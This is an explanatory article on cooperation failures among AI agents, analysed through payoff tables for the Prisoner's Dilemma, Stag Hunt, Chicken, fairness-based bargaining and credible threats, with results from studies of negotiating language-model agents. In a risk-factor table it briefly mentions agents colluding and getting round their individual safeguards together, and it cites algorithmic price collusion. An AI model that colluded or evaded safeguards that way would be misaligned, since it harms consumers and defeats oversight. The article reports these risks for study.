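# Cooperation failures among AI systems and what model-agnostic analysis can show about them

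## What is a cooperation failure among AI systems, and what makes an analysis model-agnostic?

AI systems now bid, negotiate and share resources with other AI systems on behalf of different people and firms. A cooperation failure among them is an outcome that is worse for every party than another they could have reached together. Researchers in game theory, economics and AI safety study these failures. Many of them use model-agnostic analysis, meaning that their conclusions do not depend on the systems' architecture or training. They reason instead from what each party stands to gain or lose, what it knows and what it can credibly promise. This work belongs to the wider field of cooperative AI, which *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* describes as the study of problems in which agents look for ways to jointly improve their welfare.

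*Sharing the Road* (Zhou, Chen and Li, 2026) sets up a case in which the size of the failure is easy to calculate. Two AI agents, one representing autonomous vehicles and the other human-driven ones, bargained over how to divide the width of a road. Both ran on Gemma 3 12B, a small language model from Google. In each round, both agents publicly claimed a share. If the claims added up to no more than the whole road, each agent got what it had claimed. Otherwise they went to another round, up to a limit of five, and each extra round multiplied the value of the final shares by 0.9. If all five rounds failed, a fixed rule divided the road in proportion to traffic, and the discount for delay still applied.

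Suppose both kinds of traffic are equally dense. An even split in the first round is worth 0.50 to each side. Deadlock leads to the same even split four rounds later, when it is worth only 0.50 × 0.9⁴, or about 0.33, to each side, a loss of about a third. Any first-round split from roughly 34–66 to 66–34 would have been better for both. Yet when the researchers told both agents to get as much road as possible and gave them some background facts about traffic, the agents reached a deal in only 6.67% of the equal-density trials.

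Agents can also waste value when they reach a deal. When both sides had fairness-minded instructions, 99.26% of the trials ended in a deal, but only 72.59% met the researchers' threshold for using the road, because the agents' modest claims often left part of it unclaimed. Delay also wastes value. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations over supply contracts between buyers' and sellers' agents, using nine language models. The agents closed 98.9% of the deals but took 2.98 rounds on average, where fully rational bargainers would have needed 1.25. The delay wasted between 21% and 34% of the achievable surplus (the total gain from the trade), depending on how patient the parties were.

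A deal is a cooperation failure if a different deal would have left both sides better off. In *From Chats to Markets*, Liu, Gu and colleagues (2026) had agents negotiate a price together with other terms, such as delivery time or the length of a lease. The buyer's payoff is the value of the good minus the price, plus the value of the other terms to the buyer. The seller's payoff is the price minus the cost, plus the value of those terms to the seller. The price cancels when the two payoffs are added, so changing it only moves value from one side to the other, while changing the other terms can create value. A deal that is bad for one side only because of its price is therefore not a cooperation failure. Agents built on GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and two open-weight models nearly always reached agreement, but their contracts left roughly 33% to 43% of the maximum joint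 surplus unclaimed. This was a cooperation failure because better terms and a suitable price would have benefited both sides.

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), an office market in which AI agents traded employees' belongings, the same seller's broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $65 when a stronger model sold it and $38 when a weaker one did, in parallel runs of the market. The seller received $27 less with the weaker model, but the buyer saved that amount, so no other price would have been better for both. Similarly, Liang and Xu found that the weakest group of models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations. The agent that accepts such a contract has made a mistake, but its counterpart may have done very well.

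### The Prisoner's Dilemma

The standard example of a cooperation failure is the Prisoner's Dilemma. It is a game, meaning a set of players, the actions open to each, and a payoff for each player under every combination of actions. A payoff is a number that measures how good an outcome is by that player's own goals. The payoffs below come from Clifton (2020), *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, a research agenda on preventing conflict between advanced AI systems. Each cell gives the first player's payoff and then the second player's.

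| | Second player cooperates | Second player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **First player cooperates** | −1, −1 | −3, 0 |
| **First player defects** | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |

If the second player cooperates, the first player gets −1 by cooperating and 0 by defecting. If the second player defects, the first player gets −3 by cooperating and −2 by defecting. Defecting is better by exactly 1 in both cases, so it is a dominant action, meaning one that is better than the alternatives whatever the other players do. The game is symmetric, so the same holds for the second player.

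A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. Mutual defection is the only equilibrium in this game. If both players defect, a player who switches to cooperation drops from −2 to −3. If both cooperate, either can improve from −1 to 0 by defecting. If only one defects, the other can improve from −3 to −2 by defecting too.

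Mutual defection is also a cooperation failure. A Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one party better off and none worse off, and the move from −2, −2 to −1, −1 makes both better off. The two outcomes in which only one party defects are different. Their payoffs total −3, which is worse than the total from mutual cooperation, but the lone defector gets its best possible result and would lose by any change. The other party does badly, but no alternative would be better for both.

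Games with this tension are called social dilemmas. All players gain if all cooperate, but greed or fear gives each a reason to defect. Greed is the gain from defecting on a cooperator, and fear is the extra loss from cooperating with a defector. Both equal 1 in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Stag Hunt has only fear, and Chicken has only greed.

The argument depends only on the payoffs, a single simultaneous choice with no binding agreement beforehand, and each player choosing the action with the highest payoff for itself. It therefore applies regardless of what the players are made of, and they need not be malicious or badly designed. An AI agent that serves its owner perfectly still defects if the payoffs in the table are its owner's. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) reach the same conclusion about safety work, that aligning each agent with the person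 it acts for does not prevent conflict between the agents when those people's interests diverge.

The argument does, however, depend on using the right payoffs, and a delegated agent's may differ from its owner's. A firm can instruct its negotiating agent to act more or less patiently than the firm's real cost of delay would justify. Liang and Xu treat this as a deliberate choice open to the firm. In their experiments, the patience stated in the prompts accounted for 90% of the variation that the design could explain in how the parties split the surplus. A delay may therefore look harmless under the payoffs in the prompt even when it counts as a failure under the owners' payoffs.

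### Defection, miscoordination and commitment problems

Agents can reach a jointly bad outcome for different reasons, which call for different remedies. One reason is defection, where an agent takes the action that benefits itself at the expense of the joint outcome. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, better communication would not help much, because each player already understands the situation and still does better by defecting.

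Miscoordination occurs when parties fail to settle on compatible actions even though each would accept a cooperative outcome. For example, driving works if everyone keeps left or everyone keeps right, but not if some do each. In a small demonstration, Hammond and colleagues trained two versions of GPT-3.5, a language model that is now several generations old, one on the US convention of moving right for an emergency vehicle and the other on an Indian convention of moving left. Although neither agent had anything to gain from blocking an ambulance, the pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for the same model without this training.

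Miscoordination also occurs in negotiations where the parties disagree about most things. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mind or Message?*, gave pairs of agents five issues to settle and had both sides want the same result on one of them. The agents missed that result in 76.6% of their deals, about as often as they would have by choosing at random among the packages both sides would accept. The road bargaining is a mixed case. The agents' interests clashed, because each wanted more than its counterpart would give, but a wide range of splits would have been better for both than deadlock, and they did not agree on any of them.

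A commitment problem is a failure that arises because a party cannot make a binding and believable promise, or because parties bind themselves to incompatible demands. Suppose the two players in the Prisoner's Dilemma talk first and each promises to cooperate. The promises don't change the payoffs, so each player still gains 1 by defecting. Now suppose they can sign an enforceable contract that fines a defector 2. Defecting then brings −2 instead of 0 against a cooperator, and −4 instead of −2 against a defector, so cooperation becomes the dominant action. One can call the original failure defection, because of the incentive, or a commitment problem, because of the missing contract. Since the labels overlap, it would be a mistake to count each case under only one.

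### Failure modes and risk factors

Hammond and colleagues classify these failures differently. In a report published by the Cooperative AI Foundation, they distinguish three failure modes by the agents' objectives and by whether people want the agents to cooperate.

Miscoordination, in this taxonomy, requires agents with identical or nearly identical preferences over outcomes. Two agents that want the same prize don't qualify if only one can have it. Conflict applies to mixed-motive settings, where goals are neither identical nor wholly opposed. It means any outcome that is not on the Pareto frontier, the set of outcomes from which no one can gain without someone else losing. This broad definition includes wars and lawsuits, but also overfishing and mutual defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Read literally, it also includes two agents that leave a strip of road unclaimed, and the deadlock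 over the road, even though part of the problem there was finding a common split. The taxonomy excludes wholly opposed goals from the settings where cooperation is desirable, because one side can then gain only what the other loses.

The report's third failure mode, collusion, is a different problem because it is unwanted cooperation. After petrol stations in Germany began to adopt adaptive pricing algorithms in 2017, margins rose by 28% in markets with two competing stations, according to research the report summarises. For the stations this looks like a success, because they avoided a price war that would have left both poorer, but drivers paid more. Whether cooperation is welcome depends on how it affects people outside the game, whose payoffs the table does not show. A device that helps agents trust each other can support either beneficial cooperation or collusion.

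This scheme classes commitment problems as one of seven risk factors, not as a failure mode. Risk factors are the mechanisms through which failures arise, and the report describes them as largely independent of the agents' precise incentives. The examples below also come from the report.

| Risk factor | How it can lead to failure | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | One party knows something that the others cannot check | A buyer turns down a sound used car because the seller's word is worth little |
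| Network effects | A small change in the agents or their links changes how the whole group behaves | A false claim spreads from agent to agent |
| Selection pressures | Training, or selection by developers and users, favours harmful behaviour | Groups of GPT-4 agents cooperated less over simulated generations |
| Destabilising dynamics | Agents that adapt to one another set off feedback loops | Trading algorithms contributed to the 2010 flash crash, when US stocks lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes |
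| Commitment and trust | Parties cannot make believable promises, or use binding commitments as threats | Ransomware works better when victims believe that payment will restore their data |
| Emergent agency | A group acquires goals or abilities that no member has | Separate chemistry tools, once combined, could design a dangerous compound |
| Multi-agent security | Links between agents open new routes of attack | Several agents get round their individual safeguards by working together |

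One failure can involve several of these. In one of the taxonomy's examples, private information starts a conflict, feedback between the parties makes it worse, and a lack of trust keeps them from ending it. The taxonomy acknowledges that its list is not exhaustive and that the entries overlap. Some entries also had more evidence behind them than others when it was published. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Report*, which announced the taxonomy in February 2025, noted that most of these dynamics had not yet emerged.

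### Why researchers leave the systems out

Clifton wrote in January 2020 about transformative AI, meaning AI that brings about a change at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Nobody knew when such systems would arrive or what they would look like. They might be unified agents with general abilities and far-reaching goals, or collections of specialised tools used by people, as the engineer Eric Drexler had proposed. In the second case, the parties to a conflict would be humans with very capable assistance. Clifton gave these uncertainties as the reason for discussing cooperation failures in fairly abstract terms and concentrating on questions that matter across many kinds of interaction. For example, the Prisoner's Dilemma applies to two armed states whether software makes their military decisions or only advises the people who do.

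Model-agnostic analysis can still account for ways in which machines may differ from the humans and states of older theory. The agenda lists three: their ability to make credible commitments, to modify themselves or create successors, and to model other agents. An analyst can add each ability to a game as an extra action or piece of information, without specifying the network or training that provides it.

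Some of the uncertainty has narrowed since 2020, as the negotiating agents in the experiments above are all language models. But particular models go out of date within months, and a finding about one may not hold for later models. Liang and Xu tested models from roughly three generations partly to separate regularities that persist across versions from results that change with the next update. Model-agnostic analysis also has a practical motive. Firms and governments build their agents independently, so a remedy that requires every agent to use the same learning algorithm, or that rewrites everyone's objectives, is unlikely to work. Hammond and colleagues make this point about interventions, and it also applies to predictions, because an analyst often cannot inspect the other side's system at all.

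In AI, "model" means a trained system such as Gemma 3, while in game theory it means the mathematical description of a situation, such as the table of payoffs above. "Model-agnostic" uses the first meaning. A model-agnostic analysis can hold for any AI system, but it still depends entirely on its mathematical model. If the table misdescribes the situation, the conclusion fails for every system.

"Agnostic" is also ambiguous, because an analysis can be independent of at least three things, and being independent of one does not make it independent of the others.

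An analysis can be agnostic about how the agent is built, fixing only the payoffs, the available actions and the information. The dominance argument in the Prisoner's Dilemma is an example. But it assumes that one player's choice carries no information about the other's. An agent facing a near-copy of itself might reason that the copy will probably choose as it does, and some decision theorists hold that such an agent should cooperate.

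A **bargaining procedure** is the set of rules for who may propose, accept, reject or walk away, and when. The figure of 0.33 for a deadlock over the road depends on the procedure's five-round limit, discount and fallback rule. The supply-chain study's benchmark of 1.25 rounds applies to rational players however they are built, but only in one specific game of alternating offers. A stronger kind of result covers all procedures and identifies conditions under which none of them can guarantee an efficient deal.

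An analysis can be agnostic about **which agents fill the roles**, so that even their goals may vary. If competition replaces agents that hold back with agents that don't, a process can end the same way whichever agents take part at the start. Such a process is agent-agnostic. This is a stronger claim than independence of construction, where a player's internals change but its payoffs stay fixed.

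Leaving details out of an analysis makes it valid for more systems but tends to make its predictions less specific. The bargaining rules in the road experiment are enough to show that deadlock wastes a third of the value and that many splits would avoid it, but not how often deadlock happens. When Zhou and colleagues gave a fairness objective only to the agent for autonomous vehicles, 83.70% of trials ended in agreement. When they gave it only to the agent for human-driven vehicles, 54.81% did. The bargaining rules treat the two sides alike, so the gap must come from the wording of the roles and how the language model responded to it. A payoff table can't represent the background facts about traffic in the prompts, yet removing them cut the gap from about 29 percentage points to about 16.

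Clifton pointed out a further limit, which is that AI systems and their operators will not necessarily behave like rational agents. A system with humans in the loop, or one that emerged from an evolutionary training process, may follow a complicated mix of rules of thumb that no set of payoffs captures well. The dominance argument still identifies the action with the highest payoff for such a system, but experiments are needed to show whether the system takes it.

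## When do the payoffs alone lead agents to defect or miscoordinate?

The Prisoner's Dilemma ends in mutual defection because of how its payoffs compare with one another, so any game with the same comparisons ends the same way. Game theorists write every symmetric game with two players and two actions in one general form:

| | Second player cooperates | Second player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **First player cooperates** | R, R | S, T |
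| **First player defects** | T, S | P, P |

R is the reward for mutual cooperation and P is the punishment for mutual defection. When only one player defects, the defector gets T, the temptation payoff, and the cooperator gets S, the sucker's payoff. Clifton, following the sociologists Michael Macy and Andreas Flache, counts a game as a social dilemma if it meets four conditions:

- R > P: each player gets more if both cooperate than if both defect.
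- R > S: a cooperator gets more if the other player cooperates too.
- 2R > T + S: mutual cooperation is better than an even chance of being the lone defector or the lone cooperator.
- T > R or P > S: each player has at least one reason to defect.

The difference T − R is greed, and P − S is fear. Both are purely differences between payoffs. *Greed and Fear in Network Reciprocity* warns explicitly against reading emotions into them, so the terms apply equally well to a program. Clifton's payoffs for the three classic games give these values:

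| Game | R | S | T | P | Greed (T − R) | Fear (P − S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | −1 | −3 | 0 | −2 | 1 | 1 |
| Stag Hunt | 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Chicken | 0 | −1 | 1 | −10 | 1 | −9 |

In Stag Hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only if they work together, but either can catch a hare alone. In Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. Swerving counts as cooperating and driving on as defecting.

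This version of Chicken fails the third condition, 2R > T + S, because both sides equal 0. The version in Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, has R = 3, S = 1, T = 4 and P = 0, and meets the condition because 2R is 6 and T + S is 5. The third condition limits greed by requiring greed minus fear to be less than R − P. For this reason, *Adaptive Mechanism Design* (2018), which fixed R at 3 and P at 1, had to keep greed below 1 in its Chicken games. When the players' payoffs differ, each has its own R, S, T and P, and *Fairness over Equality* (2026) requires the conditions to hold for both.

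Greed and fear are enough to work out an agent's best action. Let q be the probability that its counterpart cooperates. Defecting instead of cooperating then gains the agent T − R with probability q and P − S otherwise, so the expected gain is

q × greed + (1 − q) × fear.

The agent does better by defecting when this is positive and by cooperating when it is negative.

### Dominance needs no beliefs about the other agent

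In the Prisoner's Dilemma, greed and fear are both positive, so the expected gain from defecting is positive for every q. The agent does not need to know whether its counterpart is rational, honest or paying attention. The prediction that it will defect rests on two assumptions, which are among the weakest used in game theory: the agent picks the action that is better for it, and its choice neither influences nor reveals its counterpart's.

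However, it treats cooperation as a single choice, while real agents cooperate or defect through long series of small moves. Leibo and colleagues studied this with agents that learned by trial and error in two video games. In Gathering, two players collect apples, and either can fire a beam that temporarily removes the other from the game. In Wolfpack, two wolves chase prey, and both get a reward if they are close together when one catches it. The researchers classified the learned strategies as cooperative or defecting (in Gathering, by how often a player fired the beam), then matched them against each other and used the total rewards as R, S, T and P.

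Both games produced Prisoner's Dilemma tables, but the researchers found a factor that promoted cooperation in Gathering and discouraged it in Wolfpack. The tables alone give no reason to expect this difference. The dominance argument identifies the better of two finished strategies, but not which strategies the agents will learn. In Gathering, agents learned to be aggressive where apples were scarce or where a hit removed the rival for a long time, and were more peaceful where apples were plentiful.

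### Iterated dominance needs beliefs about rationality

Some games have no action that beats all others, but still lead rational players step by step to a bad outcome. The economist Kaushik Basu published the best-known example, the Traveler's Dilemma, in 1994. An airline has lost two identical suitcases and asks each traveller, separately, to claim a whole number of dollars from 2 to 100. If the claims match, it pays both that amount. Otherwise it pays both the lower claim, adding $2 for the traveller who made it and subtracting $2 for the other.

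If both travellers claim $100, each gets $100. But claiming $99 pays more than claiming $100 if the other traveller claims $99 or $100 (against $100, it pays $101), and the same if the other claims less. A suitable random mix of lower claims does better than claiming $100 whatever the other traveller does, so $100 is strictly dominated and a rational traveller rules it out. If neither traveller will claim $100, the same reasoning rules out $99, then $98, and so on until only $2 is left. Each traveller then gets $2, which is $98 less than if both had claimed $100.

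The first step requires only that a traveller be rational. The second also requires the traveller to believe that the other is rational, since otherwise the other might still claim $100. The third requires a belief about the other's beliefs, and there are 98 steps in all. If the airline allowed only claims of $2 and $3, one step would be enough, and the game would be a Prisoner's Dilemma with R = 3, S = 0, T = 4 and P = 2. The incentive to undercut is just as simple with 99 possible claims, but reaching the conclusion requires many more assumptions about what the travellers believe about each other.

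The argument for claiming $2 fails if a traveller has even a small doubt that the other will claim $2. Suppose a traveller thinks that the other will claim $100 with probability p and $2 otherwise. Claiming $2 brings 2 + 2p dollars on average, and claiming $99 brings 101p. The high claim is better once p exceeds 2/99, or about 2%. In experiments, people mostly claim amounts near $100 when the bonus and penalty are small and much lower amounts when they are large, although the argument for $2 is the same in both cases. Confidence in each other's rationality makes both travellers poorer. An analyst who knows only the payoffs of two AI agents can derive the $2 outcome, but needs evidence about what the agents believe before relying heavily on it as a prediction.

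### Stag Hunt and the problem of equilibrium selection

In Stag Hunt, greed is −1 and fear is 1, so if the counterpart cooperates with probability q, defecting gains an agent −q + (1 − q), or 1 − 2q, relative to cooperating. Defection is therefore better only if q is below 1/2. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both Nash equilibria. Mutual defection is also a cooperation failure, since each player gets 1 instead of 3, and it can happen even though neither would gain by exploiting the other.

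The players need a shared expectation about which equilibrium they will play. Being sure of each other's rationality does not give them this, because a rational hunter who expects to hunt alone goes for the hare. Game theorists call the question of how players settle on one of several equilibria **equilibrium selection**.

The payoffs do determine how confident an agent must be that the other will cooperate before it cooperates itself. If S falls from 0 to −8 in the same game, fear rises to 9, and cooperation has the higher expected payoff only if q exceeds 0.9. Two agents that each put the chance of cooperation at 80% should hunt the stag in the original game and the hare in the new one. Mutual cooperation is still an equilibrium, though, and gives each of them 3 as before. Insurance, or another remedy that limits what an agent loses by cooperating alone, can thus make cooperation easier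 without changing the reward for it.

Agents can miscoordinate even when their goals are identical. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) describes a game in which two agents always receive the same payoff: 0 if both take the old action, a positive amount if both take the new one, and a penalty if they differ. If both take the old action, neither can gain by switching alone, so they are in equilibrium at the worse of the two matching outcomes. In another of the paper's examples, two agents each send one of two symbols and score 1 if they match, whichever symbol they send. Agents may learn to send the first symbol in one training run and the second in another. Each pair then scores perfectly, but an agent from one run paired with an agent from the other scores 0.

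This second game is not a social dilemma, because "mutual cooperation" and "mutual defection" would be equally good. The four conditions therefore miss some cooperation failures. Testing an agent only with the partners it trained with can hide this kind of failure, so the paper recommends cross-play, which pairs agents from independent training runs.

People often coordinate using **focal points**, options that people expect each other to choose because they stand out. Harris notes in *Cooperative AI* that two people who have to name the same number between 1 and 100 will often both say 1, even though the payoffs don't favour 1 over any other number. An analysis that includes only payoffs and rationality leaves out the salience that lets them coordinate, so it cannot show whether two AI systems from different developers would find the same number salient.

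A focal point can also lead to a poor deal. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026), two language-model agents divided resources that their projects required in different amounts. Both agents asked for the same quantity of a resource in 12.5% of rounds, and 48.8% of those rounds had suboptimal outcomes.

### Chicken, where each side prefers a different equilibrium

Chicken has greed of 1 and fear of −9, so if the other driver swerves with probability q, the gain from driving on rather than swerving is q − 9(1 − q) = 10q − 9. An agent should therefore swerve if q is below 0.9 and drive on if it is above 0.9. Without randomising, the game has two equilibria, in each of which one driver swerves and the other drives on. Neither is a cooperation failure, because the driver who goes straight gets 1, its best possible payoff. But each driver prefers the equilibrium in which the other swerves.

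There is also a mixed equilibrium, in which both drivers randomise. At q = 0.9, swerving and driving on have the same expected payoff, so if each driver drives on with probability 0.1, neither can gain by changing strategy. Both drive on and crash in 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of encounters, both swerve in 81%, and exactly one swerves in the remaining 18%. Each driver's average payoff is −0.1. The crashes account for the entire loss compared with mutual swerving, because when only one driver swerves, one driver's gain cancels the other's loss.

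A worse crash makes the mixed equilibrium safer. If a crash costs each driver 100 instead of 10, each drives on with probability 0.01, crashes fall to 1 in 10,000 encounters, and the average payoff rises to −0.01. This reassuring result depends on both drivers randomising at exactly the right rate. If each instead heads for the equilibrium it prefers, both drive on and crash every time, however bad the crash is. (Each also has a reason to be the first to commit to driving on, a race that belongs with the other commitment problems.)

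A shared random signal can prevent the crashes. Suppose a public coin toss decides who swerves. The driver chosen to swerve gets −1 by swerving and −10 by refusing, and the other gets 1 by driving on and 0 by swerving. Neither gains by ignoring the coin, and each averages 0. *Combining Tree-Search, Generative Models, and Nash Bargaining Concepts in Game-Theoretic Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes an even chance of each outcome as optimal for both welfare and fairness in Chicken. But the coin works only if both drivers accept it in advance and agree on what heads means. They may not agree that an even chance is fair, particularly when one has more to gain than the other.

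### Different standards of fairness

A bargaining problem here has several efficient outcomes, and the parties prefer different ones. Suppose that two firms' AI agents must adopt the same data standard for their firms to trade. The first standard is worth 4 to the first firm and 1 to the second firm. The second standard is worth 2 to each. If the agents choose different standards, both firms get 0, the disagreement payoff. The agents can also alternate, using each standard half the time, which is worth 3 to the first firm and 1.5 to the second.

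Suppose further that neither agent wants to exploit the other, and that each follows an impartial rule for ranking outcomes. Such a rule is called a **welfare function**. Three common ones are:

- The utilitarian function adds the two payoffs.
- The egalitarian function takes the smaller of the two gains over the disagreement payoffs.
- The Nash function, named after the mathematician John Nash, multiplies the two gains.

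Since the disagreement payoffs are 0 here, each gain is simply the payoff.

| Outcome | Payoffs | Utilitarian (sum) | Egalitarian (minimum) | Nash (product) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the first standard | 4, 1 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Half and half | 3, 1.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| Always the second standard | 2, 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |

The utilitarian function picks the first standard, the egalitarian function picks the second, and the Nash function picks the even mix. If the first agent is utilitarian and the second is egalitarian, they choose different standards and both get 0, although any outcome in the table would have been better for both firms.

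The agents may not be able to settle the matter by working out which function is right. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny et al., 2021) compares these three with a fourth, the Kalai-Smorodinsky function, which gives each party the same fraction of the most it could have gained. All four meet the uncontroversial requirements of efficiency and impartiality, but they differ on further requirements that are each reasonable.

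One such requirement is that the choice should not depend on the units in which a party measures its payoffs. If the second firm's payoffs double, the two standards become worth 4, 2 and 2, 4. The utilitarian function is now indifferent between all mixes of the standards, and the egalitarian function switches to an equal mix. The Nash function's choice does not change, which is attractive when two owners' payoffs have no common unit. But the Nash function fails a different requirement, that no party should lose when the available outcomes improve. The Kalai-Smorodinsky function meets both requirements, but adding an option nobody chooses can change its result.

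*Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023), which studies compromise between agents that cannot communicate, suggests that the Nash solution may be a good focal point. This could work if enough agents expected it. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) describes how it could fail. If one side regards the Nash solution as fair and the other prefers the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, each may see the other's proposal as exploitation, even when both know all the payoffs.

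### Testing the disagreement with trained agents

Stastny and colleagues tested whether agents trained to cooperate would run into this problem. They used two social dilemmas, a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and a coin-collecting game on a grid, and two bargaining problems. The bargaining problems were a repeated version of the choice between payoffs of (4, 1) and (2, 2), and a modified coin game. They evaluated agents both with the partners they had trained with and with partners they had not (cross-play).

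One of the two learning methods, amTFT (approximate Markov tit-for-tat), trains an agent to maximise a chosen welfare function and to punish a partner that defects. The function was either utilitarian (the sum of the agents' rewards) or inequity-averse (that sum minus a penalty for unequal rewards). The other method, LOLA (learning with opponent-learning awareness), has no explicit welfare function. Each agent takes account of how its own changes affect what the other learns next.

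The researchers scored each pair under each welfare function by how far it had moved from the disagreement outcome towards the best possible result. They kept the higher score to avoid favouring one idea of fairness. A score of 1 means that the pair did as well as possible under at least one welfare function, and 0 means that it did no better than the disagreement outcome.

In the social dilemmas, agents typically cooperated in cross-play too. In the bargaining problems, their performance dropped slightly when they shared a welfare function and sharply when they didn't. These are the cross-play scores for amTFT in the modified coin game, including agents that could switch between the two functions:

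| One agent's standard | Counterpart utilitarian | Counterpart inequity-averse | Counterpart accepts either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| Inequity-averse | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Accepts either | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

A utilitarian agent paired with an inequity-averse one scored only 0.12, but the same pairing scored 0.92 when the agents' roles were reversed. Agents with different standards can therefore cooperate, but the outcome depends on which agent holds which standard. The reversed pairing succeeded perhaps because each agent followed the standard that was more generous to the other, which would leave them little to disagree about.

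Cooperation also broke down differently in the two games. In the choice between two outcomes, the amTFT agents did not mistake the other's standard of fairness for defection, but they had no way to respond to it. In the coin game, they took some of the other's moves for defection and punished a counterpart pursuing an impartial goal. Punishing defection, which protects cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, can thus make a disagreement about fairness worse.

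LOLA agents failed in the same way, although nobody had chosen a standard for them. Separate runs of the 4, 1 and 2, 2 game settled on different efficient outcomes, and agents from different runs then failed to cooperate with each other. But in the modified coin game, nearly all the LOLA agents learned roughly egalitarian behaviour, so the researchers had few real differences to test. In the 4, 1 and 2, 2 game, they discarded amTFT runs in which agents trained as utilitarians had learned the egalitarian outcome. The amTFT results for that game therefore show what happens when agents hold different standards, but give little evidence of how often training produces those differences.

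The table's last row and column show a remedy, a flexible agent with a set of acceptable welfare functions. It first checks whether its counterpart is following a different function from the set, and if so, picks again at random. It punishes only behaviour that no function in the set explains. In the pairing that scored 0.12, making the utilitarian agent flexible raised the score to 0.91, and making only its counterpart flexible raised it to 0.69. In the 4, 1 and 2, 2 game, coordination failed only when the two agents' sets had no function in common.

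All of this assumes that each agent knows the game and its counterpart's payoffs, which competing owners may have reason to misreport. Harris cites the study as an example of work on bargaining environments that are much simpler than real ones. The underlying problem also appears in richer games. *Welfare Diplomacy* (2023), which adapts the board game Diplomacy as a test for language models, includes a proof for a small board on which two players border the same neutral province. The board has two efficient equilibria in which everyone disarms but a different neighbour gets the province, so each neighbour prefers the equilibrium that gives it the province.

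Owners may not be able to prevent the problem by telling all their agents to use the same standard, because the agents could still bargain by different standards in practice. In *Beyond Arrow's Impossibility* (2026), language-model agents aligned with a particular ethical framework did not consistently get the best results by that framework's measure.

### Why flexibility does not settle it

Flexible agents are open to exploitation, as Stastny and colleagues point out. An agent that accepts either welfare function will end up following the inequity-averse one if its counterpart accepts nothing else. The data-standards example shows what this does to the incentives. Suppose that two flexible agents settle on half and half, and that a flexible agent gives way to one that insists on its preferred standard:

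| | Second agent is flexible | Second agent insists on 2, 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **First agent is flexible** | 3, 1.5 | 2, 2 |
| **First agent insists on 4, 1** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

The first agent's greed is 4 − 3 = 1 and its fear is 0 − 2 = −2. The second agent's values are 0.5 and −1. Greed is positive and fear is negative for both agents, so the choice between flexibility and insistence has the incentives of Chicken. In the mixed equilibrium, each agent insists with probability 1/3, and negotiations break down in 1/9 of cases, or about 11%.

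A cleverer policy cannot avoid this trade-off entirely. Suppose the first agent plays its part of an equilibrium that yields 4, 1, while the second plays its part of one that yields 2, 2. Against the second agent's policy, the first cannot get more than 2, or 2, 2 would not be an equilibrium outcome. Likewise, the second cannot get more than 1. The pair can therefore reach at most 2, 1. Compared with either agreement, this leaves one firm worse off and the other no better off. To do better against a counterpart with a different standard, an agent has to adopt a policy that is no longer part of an equilibrium, and the counterpart can exploit that policy.

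## Why can agents fail to commit to a deal that both prefer?

An agent gains from insisting on its preferred standard only if its counterpart believes it will keep insisting when this costs it money. A promise, too, works only if the counterpart believes it. Two agents can know each other's payoffs, want the same deal and agree on its terms, and still fail to make it because one of them would later gain by breaking it.

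### A threat that nobody should believe

Clifton illustrates credibility with a one-shot game between a Threatener and a Target. The Threatener decides whether to make a threat. If it does, the Target gives in or refuses. If the Target refuses, the Threatener decides whether to carry out the threat. In Clifton's payoffs for a simplified version, the Target loses 5 and the Threatener gains 5 if the Target gives in. If the Threatener carries out the threat, the Target loses 10 and the Threatener loses 2. Suppose both get 0 if there is no threat or if the Threatener backs down.

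Game theorists solve such a game by starting from the last move. Once the Target has refused, carrying out the threat can no longer change the Target's choice. The Threatener gets −2 by following through and 0 by backing down, so it backs down. The Target can work this out in advance, so it refuses despite the threat.

Yet the game also has a Nash equilibrium in which the threat succeeds. If the Threatener's strategy is to punish any refusal, the Target does better by giving in (−5) than by refusing (−10), and the Threatener gets 5, its best possible payoff. Neither can gain by changing strategy alone, but only because the Threatener never has to carry out its plan. A **subgame perfect equilibrium** excludes such plans by requiring the strategies to form a Nash equilibrium from every point the game could reach, including points the players don't expect to reach.

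Repetition can make the threat believable. If the Threatener will meet another target later, it loses 2 by punishing the first, but this is worthwhile if it raises the chance that the next one gives in by more than 40 percentage points, because 0.4 × 5 = 2. This fails when everyone knows the payoffs and which target is last. The threat against the last target is not credible, so the Threatener has no reason to punish the second-to-last target to build a reputation, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier target. A reputation therefore needs either a series with no known end or some doubt about what the Threatener would do.

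A commitment device changes the payoffs at the last move. If the Threatener arranges to lose 3 whenever it backs down, following through becomes its better option. A Target that knows about the arrangement gives in, so the Threatener gains 5 and loses nothing. Such devices can support extortion or trade. Clifton notes that laws enforce contracts but typically don't let people ask to be imprisoned if they fail to carry out a threat.

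Subgame perfection can also mispredict behaviour. In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to split some money and the other can reject the proposal, which leaves both with nothing. People typically reject unfair splits, even though this costs them money and there are no later rounds. Clifton treats this as equivalent to carrying out the threat, and suggests that AI systems might acquire similar habits by training with other agents.

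### Why rational parties would ever fight

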